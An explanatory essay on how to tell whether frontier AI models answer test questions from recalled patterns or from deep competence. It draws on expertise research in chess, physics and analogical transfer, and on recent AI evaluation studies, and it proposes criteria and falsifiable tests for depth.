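# Distinguishing Broad Pattern Recall from Deep Competence in Frontier AI Models

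## What is being asked, and the background needed to follow it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. When such a model answers a test question correctly, the answer may come from recall of a text, fact or solution pattern in its training data. Or it may come from competence, meaning command of the rule or structure behind a whole family of problems, including problems that were not in the training data. Recall and competence can produce identical answers on a test, but they lead to different results on less familiar problems later. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise a model, or guessing what its successors will do, therefore needs to know which one produced the answers.

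Mixed results in 2026 make this hard to settle by impression. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped to solve mathematical problems that had long been open. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that its successor and five other models, including Claude Fable 5.2, fell short of the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees on ordinary work tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in humans, but often does not in current AI.

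### Training, reasoning time and benchmarks

Frontier AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. At the start of training, the network receives a stretch of text with the next word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. In Mitchell's example, the text is "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and the network should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights to make the true next word more probable. Developers repeat this over a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts.

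The training procedure does not inherently favour understanding over memory. Storing a passage word for word lowers the error if the passage appears often enough. Storage helps little with text that is new each time, so a network predicts such text better if its weights capture something general. For example, it cannot store every possible sum, but it could learn to add. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that good next-word prediction requires an understanding of the world. He also said in 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The Yale Review essay reports both remarks, which are compatible.

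Developers then train the model further, first on human workers' choices of the better of several responses, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program scores each attempt (for example, by comparing the result with a known answer or running the code against tests), and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score depends only on the outcome, a sound derivation, a remembered answer and a lucky guess all get the same reward. Reinforcement learning of this kind also suits mathematics and programming far better than tasks that require judgement, because nobody can check success on those quickly or automatically.

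Extra reasoning time matters because it lets a model carry out more steps in sequence. A model emits text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. Many problems need more steps than that, and the number needed can't be fixed in advance. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes such problems as search. From an input $x$, the solver computes a first state $s_1 = f_1(x)$, then $s_2 = f_2(s_1)$, and so on, choosing each operation $f_t$ based on the previous state. It stops at the first state that passes a test, $H(x, s_k) = 1$. Both the path and its length $k$ depend on the problem.

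A model can get round the limit by writing down its intermediate states, because it can then read its own text back and continue from there. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, which John Pavlus describes in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) as a stream of synthetic text that comes before the answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite an idealised analysis in which a transformer (the usual design of language model) that writes $t(n)$ steps on an input of length $n$ can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, $t(n)$ steps. This result covers what a transformer could do with the right weights, but doesn't establish whether training produces them. In practice, longer reasoning can mean that a model is applying one rule correctly through two hundred steps, or that it is trying one remembered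 method after another until one gives an acceptable answer.

A benchmark is a set of test items meant to measure a capability. GSM8K has more than 8,000 school-level word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of problems that range from undergraduate to research level. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Reinforcement learning also works best on those tasks, so benchmarks tend to test what models have practiced most.

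### Four ways to get an answer right

Take the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050.

Verbatim recall retrieves the answer itself. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 appears in many books, usually with a story about the young Gauss, so a solver that has stored it can answer without doing any arithmetic. A solver that relies only on that stored answer can't give the sum from 1 to 87.

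Template recall retrieves a solution pattern and fits the new details into it. The template here is $n(n+1)/2$, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. It gives 5,050 for 100 and 3,828 for 87. The solver may never have seen 3,828 before, so producing it can look more impressive than it is. If the request changes to the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99, a solver who has only the template may put in 99 because the sum runs up to 99, and get 4,950 instead of the correct answer, 2,500.

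A solver who applies a general rule understands why the template works. In any evenly spaced list, the first and last numbers have the same total as the second and second-to-last, and so on, so the sum is the number of terms times the average of the two ends. That gives 100 × 50.5 = 5,050 for the original problem and 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the odd numbers. The solver can also tell that the rule doesn't apply to the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 10,000, because they are not evenly spaced and the pairs have different totals.

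When no known rule fits, a solver has to work out a new method. To sum the squares from 1 to 100, a solver might notice that $(k+1)^3 - k^3 = 3k^2 + 3k + 1$ and add up both sides for every $k$ from 1 to 100. Almost everything on the left cancels, leaving $101^3 - 1 = 1{,}030{,}300$. The right side is three times the wanted sum, plus three times 5,050, plus 100. The wanted sum is therefore (1,030,300 − 15,150 − 100) / 3 = 338,350.

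Which rung of this ladder applies depends on both the solver and the problem. A child who discovers the pairing trick unaided while adding the numbers from 1 to 100 has worked out a new method, even though the problem is the easiest of the set. The cancelling trick for squares is standard textbook material, so a frontier model that writes it out flawlessly may be doing template recall. A recalled solution and an invented one could match word for word. The difference is exposure, the presence of a test item or a close relative in the training data, and outsiders seldom know what a frontier model's training data contain.

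The closest published ladder, from Nwadike and colleagues, has three steps: memorisation (near-exact reproduction of a text), comprehension (learned associations that survive a paraphrase but involve no step-by-step search) and reasoning (the search described above). Their classification also depends on exposure. They suggest that a model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand can answer the next from something like "muscle memory". Their comprehension category is weaker because it includes networks that suddenly start to get unseen examples right late in training. A network that has learned a rule can therefore be classed with one that matches "people" to "populated areas" in a multiple-choice question. This distinction matters most for judging depth, and the four-step ladder makes it by separating template recall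 from applying a general rule.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the number of domains and problem types in which a model performs well. Depth is how far its competence holds as problems become less familiar, longer or less well specified. A system can have either without the other. Steven Strogatz, talking with Mitchell in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recalled an older program that played an Atari game superbly but had to relearn it from scratch if the paddle was moved a couple of pixels. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could handle unfamiliar positions but could only play chess.

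| | Shallow: fails when problems change | Deep: holds when problems change |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | The Atari program | Deep Blue |
| **Broad** | A student who has memorised the worked solutions in every subject on the syllabus | A solver who copes with unfamiliar, long and vague problems in every subject |

A model's place in this table can't be determined from a single score. Suppose a test covers ten subjects with ten questions each. In every subject, five questions are standard and five are altered so that the familiar method no longer works. One model gets all the standard questions right and all the altered ones wrong. Another gets every question right in five subjects and every question wrong in the other five. Both score 50%, but they belong in opposite corners of the table.

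Real indices hide differences in the same way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly tied overall, at 166 and 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164, while Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. Newer versions of both models have since appeared, but an average can still hide differences like these. A breakdown by subject recovers only the rows of the table, so to recover the columns an evaluator also has to vary how familiar, how long and how well specified the problems are within each subject.

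### Positions on what the models have

One camp holds that language models mostly do sophisticated retrieval. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati coined the term "approximate retrieval" for the way a model can interpolate an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data, even if it never saw the exact question. In the terms used above, this is template recall on an enormous scale. It would explain why models score well on standard tests, and why they fail when a small change to a question makes the nearest stored pattern the wrong one. Proofs of open problems are harder to explain this way, since no text contained them. A defender can reply that the model retrieved the pieces and joined them up, but "retrieval" then also covers much of what mathematicians do, which makes the claim much weaker.

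Mitchell, who often appears on this side of the argument, takes a more careful position. Her *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, written after a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, lists approximate retrieval as one of several reasons a benchmark score may overstate what a model can do. She gives equal weight to the opposite error. A model may have the capacity being tested but fail for an unrelated reason, as when it states the rule of a visual puzzle correctly but misjudges the size of the grid. Performance, meaning what a model does on particular items under particular conditions, can therefore overstate or understate what the model is able to do.

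In the Quanta Magazine conversation, Strogatz asked her about the recent AI solution of Paul Erdős's unit distance problem. The solution joined two areas of mathematics in a way mathematicians had hardly tried, and she was willing to call that combination creative. She also compared the model with EURISKO, an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat that combined ideas by the hundred and left a human to pick out the few good ones. She did not know how many wrong paths the new model had taken or how it had identified the right one. She was also unsure what it would mean for a model to "transfer" a skill to new ground when its training had included nearly all of written mathematics. This problem weakens the evidence both for and against general competence. She is firmer in her Yale Review essay, where she concludes from the models' odd errors that any internal picture of the world they have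 is unlike ours, though some of her examples, such as those from GPT-4, come from models that are now several generations old.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, approaches the question by using the models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In April 2025 Mollick proposed the term "Jagged AGI" for models that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2025). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) sets the standard at matching most human experts on most computer-based intellectual tasks, excluding physical work and most whole jobs. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. In one trial, he asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard,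 worked out how to set the lights and read its knob, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt.

Mollick found weaknesses of a different kind. Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it. But the first version was joyless, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the commentary on the poems' rhythm ignored what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had flagged none of them itself. These are single trials, Mollick chose the tasks and was the only judge, and a model can draw on plenty of existing code for similar gadgets. His label also describes a profile of results but doesn't explain how the model gets them, so someone who thinks models work by approximate retrieval could accept all of his observations.

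One can also argue that recall is part of competence, since human experts owe much of their skill to stored patterns. A doctor who recognises a common illness at a glance is recalling it, and that doesn't make the diagnosis worse. By the same reasoning, a model that draws on memory isn't incompetent merely for doing so. I think that much is right, but unlike the memorising student, a good doctor also notices when the symptoms don't fit and has some idea of what to try instead.

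## What expertise research says depth of understanding consists of

Psychologists have compared experts with beginners since the first half of the twentieth century, and much of what they know about stored patterns comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players think. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or even fewer, but the moves they considered were better. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for five seconds.

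### Stored patterns in chess

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player had five seconds to look at a position of 24 to 26 pieces from a real game. The master then put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's better memory was therefore specific to chess positions that make sense.

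Chase and Simon's explanation is that players store chunks, familiar groups of pieces that they recognise as a unit. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon timed the pauses as players put the pieces back. Pieces that followed each other within two seconds usually had a close chess relation, such as one defending the other, while pieces on either side of a longer pause had such relations not much more often than chance. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks contained a pawn chain, a castled king or a cluster of pieces of one colour, all of which are standard formations.

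If short-term memory holds a fixed number of chunks, all three players should have recalled the same number, but the master recalled nearly eight per board and the beginner about five. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into larger units or infer some of the pieces from general knowledge of such positions.

The master also recognised four of the games in a further set of nine positions, but remembering them added very little to what his stored patterns already supplied. He replaced 83% of the pieces in the games he recognised and 79% in the others.

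The result on random boards went into textbooks, although it rested on one master and four random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed the experiments that had tested players on random boards, including the 1973 study and some from their own research group. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the strongest group remembered more of the random boards than the weakest, and the exception was the 1973 study itself. The advantage is small, with an extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, corresponding to about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Strong players put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, so more guessing alone doesn't explain their advantage. Gobet and Simon think that someone who has stored a vast number of chunks will find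 a few of them on a random board by chance, and their computer simulation of chunking behaved that way.

The effect also appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 55 experiments in fields including music, programming and sport. Experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of them. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that were never published.

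This affects how to interpret an AI model's score on a scrambled test. A model that keeps a small lead on scrambled items may only have a very large store of small patterns. A steep drop in score is just as hard to interpret. A random arrangement of chess pieces has no deeper structure to understand, so a grandmaster's failure to remember one doesn't show a lack of chess skill. An altered problem tests depth only if some rule still governs it.

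### Principles in physics problems

Memory for chess positions depends on what a player can recognise, and a player could recognise a great deal without grasping any principle. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) came closer to testing whether people grasp principles. They asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. Participants could not use pencil and paper.

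The two groups made about the same number of piles, with an average of 8.4 for the doctoral students and 8.6 for the undergraduates, but they sorted the problems very differently. The undergraduates sorted by surface features, such as the objects in a problem or the terms in its wording, and described their piles as "rotational things" or "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy. They also took longer, at 45 seconds a problem against 30. Experts are usually faster, but here they seem to have spent the extra time working out what kind of problem each one was.

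In a second study, Chi and colleagues built 20 new problems in which the objects varied more or less independently of the law needed for the solution. One pair had identical wording except for the final question, but needed different laws. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems entirely by surface features. He labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their stories mentioned energy, although both depend on the conservation of momentum. A professor, who had already spent a good deal of time on the problems, disagreed with the intended classification on only one of them. A fourth-year physics student fell between the two, grouping problems by law but then splitting the groups by object, so that force problems with springs were separate from other force problems.

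The second study had only one person in each of those roles, so it illustrates the difference but is a weak measure of it. Wolf (2012) notes in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* that many researchers have since repeated the sorting task, inside and outside physics. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave it to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. They found that skill varied widely and that the better beginners overlapped considerably with graduate students. Attention to structure seems to develop gradually, and the labels "expert" and "novice" hide much of the variation.

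The difference can change a solver's answer. In one problem, a block falls from a height onto a spring, and the solver has to find the spring's maximum compression. One of the physicists thought of energy conservation as soon as she read that the block falls from a height. She then checked the rest of the problem for a definite start and finish and for anything, such as friction, that would remove energy. A novice connected the falling block with the formula for weight, $F = Mg$, and the spring with the formula for its force, $F = -kx$, and set the two equal.

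The novice's equation gives $x = Mg/k$, which is where the block would sit if someone lowered it gently onto the spring. The height of the fall has dropped out, so a fall of one metre and a fall of ten metres give the same answer. If $h$ is the distance the block falls before it touches the spring, energy conservation gives

$$Mg(h + x) = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2.$$

When a 1-kilogram block falls 1 metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the novice's method gives a maximum compression of about 1 centimetre, while the correct method gives about 15. Both of the novice's formulas are true, and a model can fail in the same way even if it has learned every fact it needs.

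Deep understanding also includes knowing how and when to apply a principle, beyond being able to name it. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems with an inclined plane, among other topics. One novice mentioned the conservation of energy, but only at the end, as one more thing that such problems involve. The experts gave the law as a method, and one of them also gave the conditions under which it applies. When eight other novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the graduate students almost always picked a subset of the words that the novices picked. But they inferred more from the text, for example that the situation has a clear "before" and "after" and no outside forces. An evaluator can therefore learn much more about whether a model has this skill from when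 it applies a law and when it declines to than from whether it can recite the law.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

Someone can know many patterns and sort problems correctly, yet still not know what to do when the usual procedure stops working. *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), by Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, distinguishes routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly, accurately and almost automatically. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when conditions change. Hatano's favourite example of routine experts was skilled abacus users, who calculate very fast without needing to understand why the bead movements give the right total.

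Routine and adaptive experts both do their usual work well, so watching them do it won't separate the two types. In a set of lecture slides, the education researcher Daniel Schwartz plots expertise on two axes, efficiency and innovation. Routine experts have a lot of efficiency, and adaptive experts have a lot of both. Schwartz calls a person with innovation but no efficiency an "annoying novice". Adaptive experts need stored routines too, because deriving every step from scratch would leave them little attention for what is new in a problem.

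Hatano and Inagaki thought that people become adaptive experts when their task varies a good deal, when they can experiment without serious consequences for failure, and when the people around them value understanding above quick results. The training of frontier models only partly fits this description. It covers an enormous variety of tasks, and a failed attempt has little consequence, but a reward that depends only on the final answer gives no credit for understanding itself. This comparison explains why excellent results on familiar work aren't enough to show that a model has deep understanding, although a theory about people is not a sound basis for predicting a model's abilities.

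### When intuition deserves trust

Much of expertise is fast recognition, which is reliable only under certain conditions. Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of human judgement, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for present cues to predict what will happen, and if the person has had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Neonatal intensive care nursing largely meets them too, and some nurses can tell that a baby has an infection before the blood test comes back. Picking stocks and forecasting distant political events do not meet them.

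Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure in either kind of environment. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and the plentiful feedback on his predictions was misleading.

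They also point out that professionals often have real skill in some parts of their job and little in others, and don't know where the boundary is. The same may well be true of AI models, which get prompt, clear feedback in mathematics and programming. On judgement tasks, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's work, the feedback comes late and may reward whatever merely looks good to a grader. A model's success in mathematics is therefore little reason to trust its research planning, even if it writes about both in the same confident tone.

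### Why people transfer so little

Transfer is using something learned in one setting to solve a problem in another. The standard demonstration uses a puzzle the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour, and the doctor can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. The best answer is to send many weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects found it, and both had help from the experimenter.

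Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same solution as the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but any large force would set off the mines on the roads to it. He splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads at the same time. In one experiment, 76% of the students who could reread the story and knew it might help found the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of those given no story.

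Another experiment tested whether students would use the general's story without being told it was relevant. They memorised it along with two irrelevant stories, in what they took to be a memory test, and then tried to solve the tumour problem. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who were not told this, three solved it, and judging by their comments, perhaps only one of those three had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well. When there were no irrelevant stories, 41% solved the problem without being prompted. These samples are small. Pedone (2001) summarises Gick and Holyoak's experiments, including a further set from 1983, as a success rate of about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and no hint, and a further 50% after a hint.

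Most of these students remembered the solution and could apply it, but it didn't occur to them that it was relevant. According to the biology-teaching review *Transfer*, students who have learned a concept often don't realise that it applies in a new context. Even people who work out a solution themselves may not apply it to a similar problem. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students what the general should do, and 22 thought of splitting the army. They could look back at their answers and had instructions to use them if possible, yet only nine of the 22 went on to split the rays.

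Remembering a similar problem can also hinder people. Other students read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines, and eight out of ten then proposed operating on the patient or inserting a tube, which the problem rules out, compared with five out of ten students who had read no story. In the experiment with the 76% success rate, students who had read the general's story came up with fewer alternative ideas than those who had read nothing. Having a template seems to make people stop looking for other solutions, whether or not the template fits.

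For AI models, the hint corresponds to elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, time and training used to bring out what a model can do. A model that solves a problem only after a hint has the knowledge but didn't apply it without prompting. A model that still fails has a different deficiency. Evaluators should report scores both with and without the hint, since a user who already knows which hint to give often doesn't need the model. The tumour problem itself is unsuitable for this test because psychology textbooks have printed the answer for half a century.

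Whether transfer is rare depends partly on what counts as a new setting. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported in 1901 that practice at judging the areas of rectangles did little to improve judgments of other shapes, and in 1993 Douglas Detterman argued that transfer hardly ever happens. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes the opposing view, that transfer happens all the time if one knows where to look. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) attributed the stalemate to researchers comparing "apples and oranges", and proposed nine dimensions along which cases of transfer can differ.

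Three of the dimensions concern what a person transfers. The skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The improvement may show up as speed, accuracy or a better approach. The memory demands also vary, since a person may only have to carry out a method or may also have to recall it and recognise that it applies. The other six dimensions describe how far apart the two settings are in subject matter, place, time, purpose (such as schoolwork or play), social setting (alone or with others) and form of the task (such as written or spoken).

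On this scheme, the general's story is far from the tumour problem in subject matter but very close in time, place and form. The hint changes none of those distances and lowers only the memory demands, which was enough to raise success from 20% to 92%. Barnett and Ceci conclude that a single figure for how well people transfer makes no sense. The same is true of a single figure for how well a model generalises, unless it is reported with what changed between training and test and by how much.

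Human performance is therefore a lower bar than critics of AI sometimes assume. It would be unfair to call a model shallow for missing an analogy that four out of five students also miss. A model's failure still matters where the work requires success, even if people fail too, but an evaluator should test people on the same altered problems, with the same hints and access to notes, before drawing conclusions about the model.

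### Learning as a test of what someone knows

Bransford and Schwartz's *Rethinking Transfer* argues that the usual experiments make people look less capable than they are. In the typical design, a subject works on a new problem without books, colleagues or a chance to try something and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz call this "sequestered problem solving", after the practice of shutting juries away from outside information. They would also test "preparation for future learning", or how quickly and how well people learn something new when they have the resources to do it. Employers already think this way, since they don't expect new staff to arrive knowing everything about the job.

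In one study, ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students had to write a plan to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group had studied the subject, and neither produced a workable plan. None of the college students, for example, mentioned that a baby eagle may imprint on the humans who feed it. By a conventional test of transfer, their extra years of education had improved only their spelling. The researchers then asked what each group would want to find out. The children wanted to know how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, what preys on their young and whether the threats had changed over time. Although the college students knew no more about eagles than the children did, they had a better idea of what to look up.

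Good questions are only a sign of faster learning, and this study didn't measure the learning itself. Charles Judd came closer in 1908, when he had boys throw darts at an underwater target, which refraction makes appear to be somewhere else. He had explained refraction to some of them. The explanation made no difference at the first depth, but when Judd changed the depth, the boys who had heard it adjusted much sooner. Testing only at the first depth would have missed this benefit.

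Bransford and Schwartz also report that people transfer more when they learn to monitor and revise their own work. This skill depends on knowing the task. To judge whether they are ready to monitor a river's water quality, for instance, people have to know what that work demands. A model that catches its slips in algebra may therefore miss the faults in a literature course, as Mollick found with Claude Fable 5.2, so evaluators need to test error-checking separately in each domain.

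### Five criteria for a model

Human experts rely heavily on stored patterns, so the criteria below don't count recall against a model. They assess what the model does when the patterns don't fit. The first four come fairly directly from the studies of physics problems, analogies, new learning and self-monitoring. Coherence over long work has less support in this research, because none of these experiments followed anyone through days of work. It belongs in the list because a solver can get every step of a large project right and still lose track of how the steps fit together.

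No single row is decisive, because a model could pass any one of these tests through exposure or fail one because of a badly written prompt. Results that agree across several rows are much harder to attribute to either cause, particularly if people have taken the same tests.

| Criterion | Counts for depth | Counts against depth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to structure over surface | The model keeps its method when only the story changes, and switches method when the wording stays almost the same but a different rule applies | The model treats problems alike because they mention the same objects, or changes its answer when only names and settings change |
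| Transfer distance | Accuracy declines gradually as subject, format and purpose move away from familiar ones, and the model sees without a hint which knowledge applies | Accuracy collapses at the first unfamiliar step, or recovers only when the prompt names the method |
| Speed of learning something new | With a manual or a few examples of an unfamiliar system, the model looks up the right things and soon makes fewer errors on new cases | The model repeats the same errors after clear feedback, or copies the examples without handling new cases |
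| Noticing and repairing its own errors | The model flags a faulty step unprompted, finds the cause and leaves correct work alone when asked to recheck | The model finds faults only after someone points them out, or abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones |
| Coherence over long work | Later parts respect earlier decisions, and when an assumption fails the model revises everything that depended on it | Each part looks sound alone, but the parts contradict each other or ignore constraints set at the start |

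## Stating a claim of competence that a test can refute

No test result can refute the claim "the model understands probability" as it stands. Defenders can blame a failure on the question's wording, and sceptics can say the model passed because it had seen the question before. The five criteria for depth don't help until someone names the problems they apply to. Before running a test, an evaluator therefore has to specify the rule that governs a family of problems, the changes in size and wording that leave the rule unchanged, the resources the model may use, and the error rate that would refute the claim.

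Long multiplication follows the same rule for numbers of any length, so a claim of competence might cover every pair of numbers up to 12 digits, written in figures or in words, with no calculator and at most one wrong product in 100. Without the 12-digit limit, people could disagree about whether a failure at 40 digits counts. If calculators were allowed, a pass might show only that the model can use one. Without a set error rate, people could disagree about whether a single wrong product refutes the claim.

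### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical English, yet most people can't follow it when they hear it. With time and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse escaped. They know the grammar, but understanding the sentence by ear takes more short-term memory than they have.

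The distinction also offers a model's defenders an easy way out, because they can put any failure down to performance. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, close it off by tying competence to behaviour. They start with a program that generates problems of any size under one rule, and they present each problem in several wordings that all have the same answer. Let $C_k$ be 1 if the model answers wording $k$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Competence then requires

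$$C_0 = C_1 = \dots = C_K = 1$$

for every problem in the family. One wrong answer refutes the claim, whatever caused it, while a clean run supports it only for the sizes and wordings in the test. This is much stricter than Chomsky's notion, since the listener who lost track of the mouse would fail too. That is why a usable claim also has to state the resources and a tolerable error rate.

Jiang and Zhai applied the idea to people standing in a line. At size $n$, the prompt contains $n$ names and $n-1$ shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", followed by a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A second version reverses some of the sentences ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles everything. The sizes doubled from 4 to 1,024, with 200 pairs of prompts at each size. Six models answered with little or no prior reasoning. The table gives percentages over all sizes, and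 the third column leaves out pairs with an unreadable answer.

| Model | Original wording right | Second wording right | Both right | Original wording right, with "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 86.2 |
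| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 64.2 |

Guessing would get both wordings right a quarter of the time, so the smallest model did little better than chance. GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 278 pairs and from wrong to right on 314. These changes nearly cancel, so its two accuracy figures are only 2 points apart and make it look stable. GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 98.3% with four names to 73.1% with 1,024, but the share of pairs it got right in both wordings fell further, from 97.0% to 56.8%.

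The last column is the most damaging to the claim of competence, because a solver who applies the ordering rule should do equally well whether people are ordered front to back or left to right. With "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, although "yes" was correct for half of them.

These figures refute the claim for models that answer almost at once. Models that reason first do far better. GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of the original questions right with no reasoning, but at its high reasoning setting it got 99.9% right on the original wording and 99.4% on the second. In a separate batch with 2,048 names, the high setting scored 94.0% on one wording and 65.0% on the other, but Jiang and Zhai had also changed how they presented the problems in that batch, so the lower scores may not be due to length.

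They also point out a shortcut. The question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one comparison, so reading that one sentence is enough to answer. A high score therefore shows that a model can reliably find and read one sentence in a long list, but not necessarily that it can chain comparisons.

### When a pass proves too little

School exams cover a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, yet teachers trust them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that teachers can do this because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two exposes the mistake.

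Their formal version starts from the set $X$ of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that labels each string valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions that only someone with the correct interpretation can get entirely right:

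$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \implies f = f^*.$$

Let $F_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models might hold. The same short exam works for models if $F_l = F_h$, or more generally if models have no misunderstandings that people lack. If models can misunderstand in other ways, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

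The study asked seven models to define concepts, then to use the ones they had defined correctly. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing an example to order and 40% of those that involved editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether an example fit the concept, which corresponds to the published failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means pure guessing.

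GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified their own output. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2%, so this kind of incoherence varies widely between models.

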